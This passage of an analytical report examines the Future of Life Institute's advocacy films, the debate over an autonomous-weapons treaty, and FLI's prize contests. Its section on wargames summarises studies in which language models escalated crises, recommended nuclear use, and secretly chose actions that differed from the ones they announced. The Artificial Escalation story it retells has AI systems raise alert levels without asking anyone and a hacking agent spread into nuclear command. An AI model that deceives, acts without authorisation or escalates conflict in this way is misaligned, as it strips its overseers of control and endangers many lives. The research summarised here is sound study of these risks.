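The last estimate assumes that the untraced money still exists in full and that Lightcone or FLI can use it. None of the estimates includes new donations or the $25 million that FLI gave the Future of Life Foundation.

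FLI's future spending is the other large uncertainty. Its budget grew by a factor of 2.7 between 2024 and 2025, and the money would run out sooner if that growth continued. If FLI instead received $21.05 million a year from Lightcone, as it did in 2024, and Lightcone made no other grants, the $174.4 million would last about eight years even without investment returns.

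## The films Slaughterbots and Artificial Escalation

FLI's best-known film is *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which swarms of tiny drones hunt down and kill people. It ends with an appeal to stop such weapons. FLI released a sequel in 2021 and *Artificial Escalation*, about AI and nuclear war, in 2023. FLI used all three short fictional films to press governments for new rules.

### What counts as an advocacy film

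An advocacy film is a film that a campaigning organization makes or commissions to win support for a stated position. Its purpose defines it, so it can take the form of almost any other kind of film.

Documentaries, including those made by campaigns, deal with real people and events, so viewers can check them against what happened. *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018), for example, covers deaths involving robots, including that of a Volkswagen worker in 2015. Science fiction invents its events, usually to entertain. *The Terminator* has probably made many people nervous about armed machines, but it was not made to promote a treaty. Advertisers usually pay to show a short message to people who did not ask for it, whereas *Slaughterbots* spread largely because viewers shared it.

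A government or charity can also pay for a film that advocates nothing specific and is closer to teaching material. The Dutch foreign ministry commissioned a fictional film about military AI for a conference in The Hague in February 2023. The ministry wanted a realistic picture of the future that would raise questions, and the delegates debated the scenarios afterwards.

*Slaughterbots* is fiction, but it opens like a recording of a real product launch, with a chief executive on a stage in front of an audience. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who started the project and appears in the film, writes that many AI researchers thought the presentation was real (Russell, 2022). He took their mistake as a sign of how advanced the technology already was. It also shows how easily the format can mislead, since these viewers knew more about AI than most people do.

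Stuart Russell appears as himself at the end of *Slaughterbots* and describes what viewers have just seen as a short film, which corrects the impression that the product launch is real. Anyone who stops early or sees only a clip of the launch misses this correction. The fictional arms company also has its own website.

### How Slaughterbots was made

Russell had been working on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, since 2013, when Human Rights Watch asked him to support a campaign against them. He gave talks at the United Nations and helped launch a 2015 open letter that 4,667 AI researchers signed. By 2017 he thought campaigners needed to show people the danger. In an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he told Crowder (2017) that a senior US defence official had assured him autonomous weapons would not take over the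 world like Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, though he had never been worried about that.

Russell wrote a one-page outline and then happened to meet people who could produce it at Space Digital, a British film and effects company. The film kept little of his outline. The company came up with the chief executive's presentation and, Russell thinks, the name. Matt Wood wrote the script and Stewart Sugg directed.

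FLI paid for the production. Russell told Crowder that the funding came after he and the company had roughly agreed on a script, which suggests that FLI was backing someone else's project. Sugg's web page about the film, *VIRAL SHORT*, instead credits FLI with commissioning it. Both accounts could be right if FLI formally commissioned a film whose content other people had already worked out.

Slaughterbots lasts just under eight minutes. The chief executive of StratoEnergetics demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises faces, dodges capture and carries a small explosive charge, which blasts open a dummy's skull. He tells the audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that $25 million buys enough drones to kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones to murder members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell warns at the end that the film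 shows the result of "integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". He accepts that AI could bring great benefits, even in defence, but wants to stop machines from choosing whom to kill.

*Slaughterbots* premiered in Geneva in November 2017 at a meeting of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons its members consider excessively cruel or indiscriminate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, hosted the event. After Russell's presentation, the Russian ambassador angrily asked him why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons were 25 or 30 years away.

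*Slaughterbots* had more than two million views by late December 2017. The Future of Life Institute's press release *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI* (2021) put the total at over 70 million. It gave no breakdown, but the number presumably includes copies on several platforms. The total doesn't measure how many people watched to the end.

FLI released the sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, on 30 November 2021, two weeks before a major CCW conference. Space Film & VFX produced it, and it had over two million YouTube views within about a week. FLI linked the film to the Red Cross's proposal for a binding ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In its *Special Newsletter* about the film, FLI asked readers to sign an Amnesty International petition (Jones, 2021).

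### The argument for a treaty

Put together, the film and Russell's explanations of it make an argument with six premises:

1. The components already exist and are cheap.
2. Weapons that need no pilots can kill as many people as the attacker can afford to target.
3. Manufacturers could mass-produce these weapons.
4. There is no good defence against a large swarm.
5. Victims may not be able to tell who attacked them.
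6. A treaty could prevent mass production, even if it could not stop people from building a few drones at home.

Russell told Crowder that the weapon required a good engineering effort but no research breakthroughs. He guessed that a wartime crash programme would need less than two years. A Swiss government drone centre tested a three-gram explosive charge on a model head in April 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive.

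The second premise matters most. An army flying 10,000 drones by remote control needs thousands of trained pilots. If software flies the drones and chooses the targets, the army only needs to buy more drones. Russell compared this to Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees. He estimated that one shipping container could hold a million small drones. The film's speculative price of $25 million to kill half a city illustrates his point. In a city of a million people, that would be $50 per victim if every drone reached its target.

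In the film, nobody can identify the attackers, which makes such an attack more tempting. A government that might use nuclear weapons expects retaliation, partly because its victim would probably know who was responsible. Russell says less about this premise than about the others, and the argument for a treaty can hold without it, since cheap mass killing would be dangerous even if everyone knew who had done it.

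Russell's model for the treaty is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the convention keeps large quantities off the market, partly by making companies check who their customers are. He thinks a similar system could work for drones. A group with a few dozen drones might as well fly them by hand, so autonomy becomes a serious danger only when someone has thousands.

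### Scharre's objections and the reply

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the US Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, published a critique of *Slaughterbots* in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in December 2017. His think tank, the Center for a New American Security, posted its opening as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). Scharre thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban.

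He accepted that the technology existed but objected to the film's assumptions about governments, defences and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), an opinion article that sides with him, quotes his objections at length. Russell replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn, all of FLI. The right-hand column below combines their reply with what Russell had told Crowder a month earlier.

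| Scharre's objection | Answer from Russell and FLI |
|---|---|
| Governments are unlikely to mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction. | Autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, because attackers can scale them up. |
| Defences exist. Troops can jam, shoot down or net small drones, and chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. | Russell knew of no effective defence against very large swarms. The US Navy's laser could hit only one drone at a time. |
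| Governments can keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, who could not coordinate huge attacks anyway. | Limiting production keeps large quantities off the market, where terrorists might otherwise get them. |
| A ban would not stop terrorists from making crude drones of their own. | The ban is meant to prevent large-scale attacks. Earlier weapons treaties have worked even though some people broke them. |

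Scharre thinks terrorists will inevitably get small autonomous drones but will never have enough for mass killing. Russell mostly agrees that they will have only small numbers. The two disagree mainly about whether governments will build huge stocks if no treaty stops them, and whether defences will keep up if they do.

Scharre similarly wrote in February 2018, in his last contribution to the exchange, that both sides agreed about what was technically feasible but expected people and institutions to react differently (CNAS, 2018). By then attackers had launched 13 homemade drones at a Russian air base in Syria. Scharre predicted larger attacks with more autonomous drones, but still doubted that non-state groups could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

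The two men made much the same arguments a year later. Scharre told Breaking Defense (2019) that people have more reason to invest in countermeasures as a threat grows. Russell accepted that inspectors could not find everyone building a few drones, but thought a treaty would stop countries and companies from openly making swarms.

Another objection concerns the campaigners' common argument that autonomous weapons could not distinguish soldiers from civilians, as the laws of war require. A critic of the ban observed in the Heritage Foundation's *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided* that the drones in *Slaughterbots* are extremely good at telling people apart. Scharre even doubted that a ban would cover them. This is a problem for the wider campaign but less of one for Russell, who considers the focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. The Red Cross proposal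 that FLI adopted for the sequel also avoids the problem, because it would ban autonomous weapons that target people, however accurate they are.

### How the premises have held up

Wars since 2017 have confirmed that small armed drones are cheap and that armies can use them in large numbers. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a 2025 overview, says that drones and partly autonomous weapons have rapidly changed how armies fight in Ukraine and the Middle East. It also warns that their low prices make terrorists more likely to get them. But a US plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations by then, so mass production is harder for some governments than the film suggests.

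Full autonomy has come more slowly. According to Semafor's *Autonomous weapons need more guardrails as AI takes hold* (October 2025), a person often flies the drone, finds the target and then switches the drone to autonomous mode so that jamming cannot stop the attack. In July, Choussat (2026) explained that human pilots remain necessary because battlefield drones must deal with camouflage, decoys and defences, and avoid their own side's troops. But he considers drones for indiscriminate mass killing easier to design, because they do not need to make these distinctions. If he is right, the danger Russell fears could arrive before armies can rely on autonomous drones in ordinary combat.

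FLI overstated the evidence in 2021 when it announced that "slaughterbots have been used on the battlefield". It was probably referring to the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that, according to a UN report, may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 without human control. The Kargu-2 is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosives. It is an autonomous weapon, or close to one, but very different from a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and flies in a swarm of thousands. No army has openly used anything like that.

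The evidence on defences is mixed. Jamming works well enough that armies have turned to autonomy to get around it, and Russian and Ukrainian troops hang nets over roads and vehicles, much as Scharre suggested. These methods save lives in particular places but offer little protection to a whole city, and jamming a pilot's signal does not stop an autonomous drone. Over time this probably favours Russell's view, though someone may invent a good defence against swarms.

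People can only guess whether terrorists could get large numbers of these drones. In the online discussion of Choussat's essay *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, one side argues that groups will smuggle mass-produced drones as they now smuggle guns, while a sceptic doubts that killer drone swarms will ever become an ordinary commodity. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, challenges both Russell and Scharre by arguing that the film's drones would be easy to mass-produce but that autonomous weapons are probably inevitable.

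The treaty premise is still untested because there is no treaty. In December 2017, Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and most of that time has passed. The CCW makes decisions by consensus, so one country can block progress. FLI timed the sequel to influence the CCW's December 2021 conference, which ended without agreement on a ban. Russell blamed the US and Russia for preventing talks on anything legally binding.

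As he expected, supporters turned to the UN General Assembly, which does not need unanimity. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that arranged further talks on autonomous weapons but created no binding rules. Russia was among the three countries that voted against it. The UN secretary-general had called for a treaty by 2026, when the CCW's expert group was also due to report to the convention's next review conference.

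### Artificial Escalation and its route to nuclear war

Space Film & VFX also produced *Artificial Escalation*, which FLI released in July 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists featured it in *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023). The story takes place in 2032, after the US and China have built AI into their nuclear command, control and communications systems, the networks that detect attacks, inform leaders and carry their orders. On its web page *Artificial Escalation*, FLI names three dangers: unreliable AI, the loss of time to think, and political rivalry that leads countries to use systems they have not properly tested.

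FLI based the film on a longer, minute-by-minute story, which it published as *Artificial Escalation*. In the story, the US has an AI adviser called TLDR, which learned from simulations and the advice of human experts. It is much faster than the experts and agrees with them closely. China has a similar system. The times below are in US Mountain Time, early on 26 October 2032.

| Time | What happens | What the AI does |
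|---|---|---|
| 2:18–2:22 | A Chinese drone malfunctions and strays over Taiwan, which shoots it down. | TLDR correctly identifies the drone and offers options. |
| 2:26 | China launches a cyberattack on Taiwan's military network. | China's system proposes the attack. The AI hacking agent then spreads into US nuclear command. |
| 2:27–2:28 | Each country detects the other's preparations and raises its own alert level. | The systems make some of these changes without asking anyone. |
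| 2:28–2:32 | Chinese software feeds false data to the US, and US "cyberdefenses" attack Chinese networks. | TLDR receives contradictory data unlike anything in its training. |
| 2:32–2:41 | The US moves to its second-highest alert level. China orders underwater drones closer to US submarines. | Both systems recommend these steps, and people accept them. |
| 2:42–2:49 | A Chinese drone blows itself up beside the submarine USS Nebraska and sinks it. | The drone is trying to avoid capture. Nobody ordered it to attack. |
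| 2:50–3:15 | The US disables 176 Chinese nuclear warheads. | AI tools help to sabotage them after the president approves. |
| 3:00–3:32 | China attacks Taiwanese air defences, and Taiwan fires 34 cruise missiles at the mainland. | None stated. |
| 3:51–3:55 | China launches 376 nuclear warheads, thinking the missiles may be nuclear. The US responds with 699. | None stated. |

In *Artificial Escalation*, nuclear war begins about an hour and a half after a drone is lost. 1,023 warheads reach their targets, several hundred million people die in the first week, and smoke in the atmosphere then destroys most of the world's food production.

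In *Artificial Escalation*, AI matters most in the first half-hour of the crisis, when it turns a small incident into a confusing emergency and leaves people too little time to work out what is happening. After the submarine sinks, people make most of the important decisions. The war also depends on choices governments made years earlier. The US gave Taiwan missiles that can carry nuclear warheads and refused inspections, China adopted a policy of launching its weapons as soon as it detects an attack, and the two countries never set up a communication channel they trusted. A reliable hotline might have prevented the war even with both AI systems in place.

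Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending that agreement to all nuclear-armed states. Both governments in *Artificial Escalation* could have kept such an agreement and still ended up at war, because no AI system in the film orders a nuclear launch, but bad information from AI shapes what leaders believe. FLI therefore wants broader limits on AI in nuclear command, and better safeguards where countries use it. It has also funded expert discussions, including a February 2025 roundtable that produced the Federation of American Scientists' *AI X Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025).

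### What wargames with language models add

Researchers have tested how general language models, like those behind chatbots, behave in simulated crises. The results are relevant to some steps in the film, though the film's TLDR is a specialised military system that combines data from satellites, ships and radar.

In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight invented countries. Most models escalated conflicts, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some got into arms races that occasionally ended in nuclear attacks. In a separate US–China wargame without nuclear options, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than human national-security experts.

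Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident was told.

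Threats in Payne's games provoked counter-escalation more often than they made the other side back down. No model made concessions or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but happened. The counter-escalation supports the part of the film in which each side responds to the other's preparations with more of its own.

Deadlines also changed the results. Claude won all its games against other models when there was no explicit deadline, but only 33% when there was one. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would otherwise lose. The film is about a different kind of time pressure. Its officers have only minutes or seconds to check a machine's output, while a model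 facing a deadline in Payne's game still had a full turn to reason.

In the largest of these studies, the models advised a government instead of running one, which is closer to how TLDR works. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts and gave each prompt to eight models five times. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to choose one of five recommendations: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

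| Result in the escalation scenarios | Figure |
|---|---|
| Lowest share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use | 8% (ERNIE) |
| Highest share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or use | 23% (GLM) |
| Highest share recommending actual nuclear use | 1.9% (Gemini) |
| Prompts on which all five runs agreed | 43% |
| Prompts on which at least four runs agreed | 67% |

Nearly all of GLM's nuclear recommendations were for threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation, doing so 58% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three chose them more often when the prompt mentioned a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

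The low agreement between runs is especially relevant to the film because a commander who asked the same question again would often get different advice. The models did have some consistent preferences, since random guessing among five options would produce five identical answers less than 1% of the time. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows answers to vary. A military system could use a stricter one, which would make the advice more consistent but not better.

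Escalation may also be easier to reduce than the early results suggested. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier study's wargame with two simple, non-technical changes and substantially reduced escalation. This weakens the argument that language models are inherently prone to escalation. It is less reassuring about the film's scenario, in which the AI fails because a real crisis is nothing like its training.

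None of these experiments tests the step the film depends on most, where officers accept a machine's recommendation almost as if it were an order. Testing this would require putting people under time pressure and giving them advice that is sometimes wrong. Newer models have also surpassed the ones used in the experiments, so the exact rates may already be out of date.

### Whether the films changed opinion

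The closest study of fiction and killer robots is Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter's *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), a survey experiment with US respondents. People who had watched a larger number of frightening films about armed AI were more opposed to autonomous weapons. This does not prove that the films changed their minds, since people who already fear such machines may be drawn to films about them. The experiment tested whether reminding people of science fiction affected their answers, with mixed results.

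Young and Carpenter studied popular entertainment, which people may watch for years, and did not test an advocacy film. *Slaughterbots* is a single short film that ends with an explicit request. Its first audience was diplomats, and a survey of the general public could not show how such a film affects them.

Another experiment suggests that the film could backfire. Michael Horowitz, in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), found that Americans became more supportive of developing autonomous weapons when they heard that other countries or non-state groups were developing them. *Slaughterbots* shows unknown attackers using such weapons. Some viewers might conclude that their own country needs them too, although Russell's closing appeal discourages that conclusion.

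An Ipsos poll in December 2018, a year after Slaughterbots was released, found that 61% of adults across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Russell later cited another poll with the same figure across 28 countries. Neither figure separates people who had seen the film from people who had not, so the polls cannot show whether it changed public opinion.

There is better evidence that the film changed how the media portrayed the issue. Russell noticed that stills from *Slaughterbots* were gradually replacing pictures of Terminators in articles about autonomous weapons. This was one of his main aims, because he thought the Terminator image led people to dismiss the subject as science fiction. He is not a neutral observer, but his claim is modest and could be checked against newspaper archives. There seems to be no comparable evidence that *Artificial Escalation* had any effect.

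### Which films Buterin's gift could have paid for

The gift could not have paid for *Slaughterbots*, which FLI released three and a half years before Buterin sent the coins.

The gift could have paid for the 2021 sequel, which came out six months later. But FLI started the year with some money from earlier donors and may have begun the film before May. Its published accounts do not separate the cost of films from other spending.

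*Artificial Escalation* almost certainly depended on the gift, since nearly all the money FLI had in 2022 and 2023 came from it. The film probably used only a small part of that money. FLI spent roughly $1.7 million on all its media and outreach in those two years, so if that total includes the film, the film cost less than 0.4% of what FLI had at the end of 2021.

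## Contests for stories, art and imagined worlds

FLI has also paid for stories, videos, games and artwork through public contests. It held three large ones, in 2022, 2024 and 2025, and a small meme contest in 2026. It had also co-hosted a short fiction contest in 2020, before Buterin's gift. Nearly all of FLI's money in the later years came from the gift, so in practice the gift paid for the prizes. The three large contests together cost between $230,000 and $290,000 in prize money, or about 0.05% of what FLI had at the end of 2021.

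### How a contest differs from a grant or a commission

In a prize contest, a sponsor announces a subject, a deadline and the criteria for winning. People make work at their own expense, and the sponsor awards prize money to the entries its judges like best. With a grant or a commission, the funder and the creator agree on the money before the work is made.

| | Prize contest | Grant | Commission |
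|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the premise | The sponsor | Usually the applicant, within the funder's priorities | The client |
| Who pays for failed work | The entrants | The funder | Usually the client |
| Who judges, and when | The sponsor's judges, once the work is finished | The funder, before the work starts | The client, at every stage |
| Who owns the result | Usually the entrant | Usually the recipient | Usually the client, depending on the contract |

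A funder who gives grants to ten video makers pays all ten, even if only two make good videos, whereas a contest sponsor pays only those two. But the sponsor gives up the chance to ask for changes while the videos are being made, so it influences them almost entirely through the brief and the choice of judges.

The sponsor can also get a lot of free material. Under the rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024), the web page for its second large contest, all entrants, including those who won nothing, kept the rights to their work but gave FLI a permanent, free licence to host and share it.

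### The 2022 worldbuilding contest

Worldbuilding means inventing a detailed and consistent fictional world, as novelists and screenwriters do before writing a story. In January 2022 FLI invited teams to build a world for 2045 that was plausible and "aspirational". Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, was looking for futures that people might want to work towards rather than perfect utopias.

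In its launch post, *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*, FLI fixed much of this world in advance. Under the contest's rules, artificial general intelligence (AGI) had existed for at least five years and AI was transforming the world "sector by sector". The US, the EU and China had kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America were rising quickly. There had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the future was looking bright.

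Each team had to submit four things:

- a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic for each year
- two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words, each about a day in someone's life in 2045
- answers to 14 questions
- an original piece of art, video, music or other non-text media

Entrants had to explain how their world had kept AGI safe and avoided an arms race, who held power in the US, the EU and China, and whether wealth had become more or less equal. The stories and answers alone could total 5,750 words. Some readers of the launch post liked the idea but were put off by the media piece because they could write but not draw or compose.

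According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. FLI advertised a purse of up to $100,000, but the prizes in its launch post add up to at most $70,000. The post listed one first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each, for a total of $60,000. The judges could also award up to five extra prizes of up to $2,000 each.

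FLI published 20 finalists in May and asked the public for comments before announcing the winners in June. Jackson Wagner, a contestant with no other connection to FLI, helped publicise the request in *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* and recommended his favourites.

*Hall of Mirrors*, which won a third-place prize, shows how far entrants could stretch the rules. People in this world have developed AGI but keep it at a distance, so it has little practical effect. Narrow AI, meaning systems that each do a limited range of tasks, changes almost everything. Medicine and therapy improve a great deal, but inequality persists, and AI splits society into media bubbles whose members can no longer agree on what is happening. The bubbles also help sustain the people in them. The Future of Life Institute asked its podcast listeners whether they could get excited about a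 world with these trade-offs, and many people probably couldn't.

In *To Light*, another winning world, the author Mako imagines safety tests that reveal what an AI system really intends and expects before anyone releases it. No such test exists for today's systems, so the story describes a research goal more than a policy a government could adopt.

A joint team from CSER and another Cambridge research centre won one of the second prizes, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). FLI had hoped the contest would introduce it to people outside its existing network, but this prize went to people already close to it, as CSER and FLI share a co-founder.

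In 2023 FLI interviewed the creators of the eight top worlds for a podcast series, *Imagine A World*. FLI told listeners it was "not endorsing any one idea" and wanted more people to discuss which futures excite them. It had earlier considered working with screenwriters and filmmakers on fiction based on the winning worlds, or placing the stories in major publications.

### The argument over the ground rules

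The contest drew strong criticism in comments on the launch post, mostly from people who also worry about AI. Several thought AGI would lead to superintelligence within a few years. If so, a world with five-year-old AGI and a familiar balance of power between the US, the EU and China is not plausible, and no entry could satisfy all the rules.

One commenter compared the contest to asking, in January 2020, for optimistic stories about the coming COVID pandemic. Writers would have imagined a virus that was less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and masks that worked better. Governments guided by these stories would have chosen bad policies, because optimism does not make a virus milder. Entrants might similarly assume that AI is easy to control, since their story has to end well. The commenter wanted FLI to penalise entries that made the problem easy and reward those in which people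 did something difficult to solve it.

A member of the contest team replied that the scenario was meant to be interesting but not too interesting. The rules introduced one big change, the arrival of AGI, and kept much of the rest of the world recognisable. FLI planned to explore more radical assumptions later.

The analogy seems right to me about the risk of using the entries as policy advice, which was one of FLI's stated aims.

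One commenter, who later became a finalist, reported that many of the stories were surprisingly gloomy about big corporations and the climate, yet treated controlling AI as a minor difficulty. This is roughly what one would expect from the analogy. The objection is weaker if the entries serve only to start a conversation about what people want.

The launch post also warned that if campaigners describe a danger too vividly, people may respond to the mere possibility of disaster, however unlikely, and turn against the technology altogether. FLI hoped the winning worlds would give it something positive to present alongside its warnings, but its next two contests focused on the dangers.

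### Superintelligence Imagined

The second large contest ran from 31 May to 31 August 2024. FLI wanted creative educational material that would answer the question "What is superintelligence, and how might it threaten humanity?" Entrants could use any medium and aim at any audience. In text that FAD Magazine published, Anthony Aguirre said the public needed to understand what superintelligent AI could mean and called art a powerful tool for education.

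FLI judged entries on three criteria. The most important was how well an entry conveyed the risks of superintelligence, and FLI warned that entries weak on this were "very unlikely to succeed". The other two were scientific accuracy and how easily the work could reach a large audience.

Nine judges scored the entries, including a compliance manager at Google, an artist studying for a doctorate at Oxford and a writer with a book on AI ethics. At least three had links to FLI: Ben Cumming was its communications director, Emily Schwartz was a partner at its outside communications firm, Bryson Gillette, and Beatrice Erkers worked at the Foresight Institute, which FLI had recommended for funding in 2022. The panel was therefore not fully independent of the sponsor, though these links don't show that the judging was unfair.

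More than 180 entries arrived. FLI had planned five prizes of $10,000 each, but it liked one film so much that it added a $20,000 grand prize, bringing the total to $70,000. Seven runners-up received a place on the website but no prize money.

The film was *Writing Doom*, by the British filmmaker Suzy Shepherd. It takes place in the writers' room of a television series, where the team has to make a superintelligent AI the villain of the next season. A newcomer with a PhD in machine learning helps them work out how such a system might behave and why it would become an enemy. The writers' doubts let Shepherd raise objections that a viewer might have. One judge praised the film's version of the paperclip maximiser, which uses a goal involving chess. The original thought experiment imagines an AI that pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips so single-mindedly that it destroys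 everything else.

Shepherd made *Writing Doom* for a broad audience new to these ideas. The judges' praise is some evidence of the film's quality, but FLI's contest page gives no viewing figures to show how many people it reached.

The other five winners were:

- a set of magazine covers from the future, with sources for each
- a video interview with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning
- an explainer for young viewers around the world that uses LEGO animation
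- *The Great Plan*, a story about a president who announces a plan that nobody is allowed to question
- *Zara Mars*, a graphic novel with a discussion guide for students

The interview is the clearest case of the contest leading to new work. Its maker, who runs the YouTube channel Dr Waku, wrote that Bengio would probably not have taken part without the competition. By contrast, the anonymous maker of one runner-up, an 80-minute animated film about existential risk, had started work before the contest opened.

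### The Keep the Future Human contest

The third contest promoted a single essay, *Keep the Future Human*, in which Aguirre argues that society should "close the gates" on AGI and superintelligence while still using AI for medicine, science and other benefits. The contest offered more than $100,000 for digital media that would spread the essay's main ideas and motivate people to act, according to its page, Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* (2025). FLI suggested that entrants first spend two or three hours reading the essay.

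Aguirre and his colleagues at FLI judged each entry on its execution, how well it engaged with the essay and served the contest's goals, and how easily it could reach people. FLI's suggestions for entries included a video summary, a comic-book version, a story set in 2050 and a plank for a political party's platform.

FLI paid more attention to distribution than it had in 2024. Entrants could submit a plan for reaching a particular audience and compete for grants of $500 or more to carry it out. Winners had to publish their work in the 48 hours before FLI announced the results, which concentrated the publicity. Anyone who persuaded another person to enter received a $30 Amazon voucher if the entry was sincere.

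The Future of Life Institute received more than 300 entries, according to its *Wrapping up 2025* (2025). It had advertised five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500, but it gave nine special prizes.

| Grand prize winner | Makers | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| *The AI After Tomorrow* | Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi | A board game in which two players cooperate to contain an AGI |
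| *The Alignment Game* | Radina Kraeva | A simulation in which the player sets AI policy and reaches one of six futures |
| *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* | Vin Sixsmith and Renzo Stadhouder | A 3D animation about the AGI race and four measures to prevent uncontrolled AGI |
| *The Choice Before Us* | Nick Shapiro | A game in which the player runs an AI startup |
| *The Button* | Vaibhav Jain | A short story about a safety researcher at a leading AI company |

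Three of the five are games, which suit the essay's argument about competition. In *The Choice Before Us*, the player makes breakthroughs that help humanity, but the same work moves the company's systems towards AGI by making them more autonomous, general and intelligent. A player who is tempted to continue may understand the companies' behaviour better than someone who has only read about their race. *The Button* follows a researcher inside a company who is terrified that her side will win.

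### The 2026 meme contest

FLI's 2026 contest was much smaller. It promoted an essay by Emilia Javorsky, director of FLI's Futures programme, on why the current approach to AI has not produced a cure for cancer and what might work better. mmfli announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum and invited people to post memes about the essay on X or Instagram, mentioning it and tagging FLI.

Any meme with at least 1,000 likes would earn a $100 gift card. The most-liked meme would earn $500, and FLI's own favourite would earn $250.

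### Could an entry that disagreed with FLI have won?

The answer changed from contest to contest.

| Contest | What a winner had to accept | Chance for an entry that rejected FLI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | AGI exists and the world is doing well | Good, if the disagreement was about policy |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Superintelligence is dangerous | Poor, unless the disagreement was about remedies |
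| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | The essay's ideas deserve support | Almost none |
| Memes, 2026 | The meme must cover the essay's ideas and mention it | Possible for the prizes based on likes |

In 2022 FLI asked entrants how AGI had remained safe but did not prescribe an answer. They could have credited the good future to free markets, a world government or luck. The rules excluded worlds that had decided never to build AGI, although Aguirre recommended something close to that for FLI three years later.

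The 2024 reading list included arguments against the risks of superintelligence. FLI included them because the audience might be sceptical and entrants might want to answer them. An artist who found those arguments convincing could have made a brilliant film and still failed the main criterion. Entrants had more freedom to choose a response to the danger, since the criteria did not mention a pause, a ban or any particular law.

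In 2025 even that freedom largely disappeared. An entry that sharply criticized the essay could have shown that the entrant understood it and might have started a public discussion, two of FLI's aims. But it could hardly have motivated people to further the essay's ideas, and the essay's author would have been judging it.

The meme contest was more open, perhaps by accident. Under the announced terms, a meme mocking the essay could have won $100 if a thousand people liked it.

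### Wider visions or cheap agreement

Most of the evidence that contests widen the range of visions comes from 2022. *Hall of Mirrors* and *To Light* disagree about what to do with AGI, and FLI gave each of them money and a podcast episode without endorsing either. A grant programme would have tended to favour people with a record of good work, whereas these contests were open to almost anyone, of any age, in any country. Even in 2024 and 2025, entrants could choose their own form, and few campaign offices would have thought of a writers' room comedy of ideas or a cooperative board game themselves.

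Critics could answer that in those two years FLI asked for many versions of one conclusion and got them at a low price.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Prize money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | 144 | $60,000 to $70,000 listed, up to $100,000 advertised | $417 to $486, or up to $694 |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Over 180 | $70,000 | About $390 |
| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Over 300 | $100,000 to $122,500 | About $330 to $410 |

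The upper figure for 2025 assumes that all nine special prizes were worth the advertised $2,500. None of the figures includes staff time, vouchers or publicity. The averages also don't show that in 2024, six entries shared all the prize money and more than 170 earned nothing. If a typical entry took 40 hours, FLI paid about $10 per hour of work that year. It paid a single design and multimedia company, Worldview Studio, six times the 2024 prize fund.

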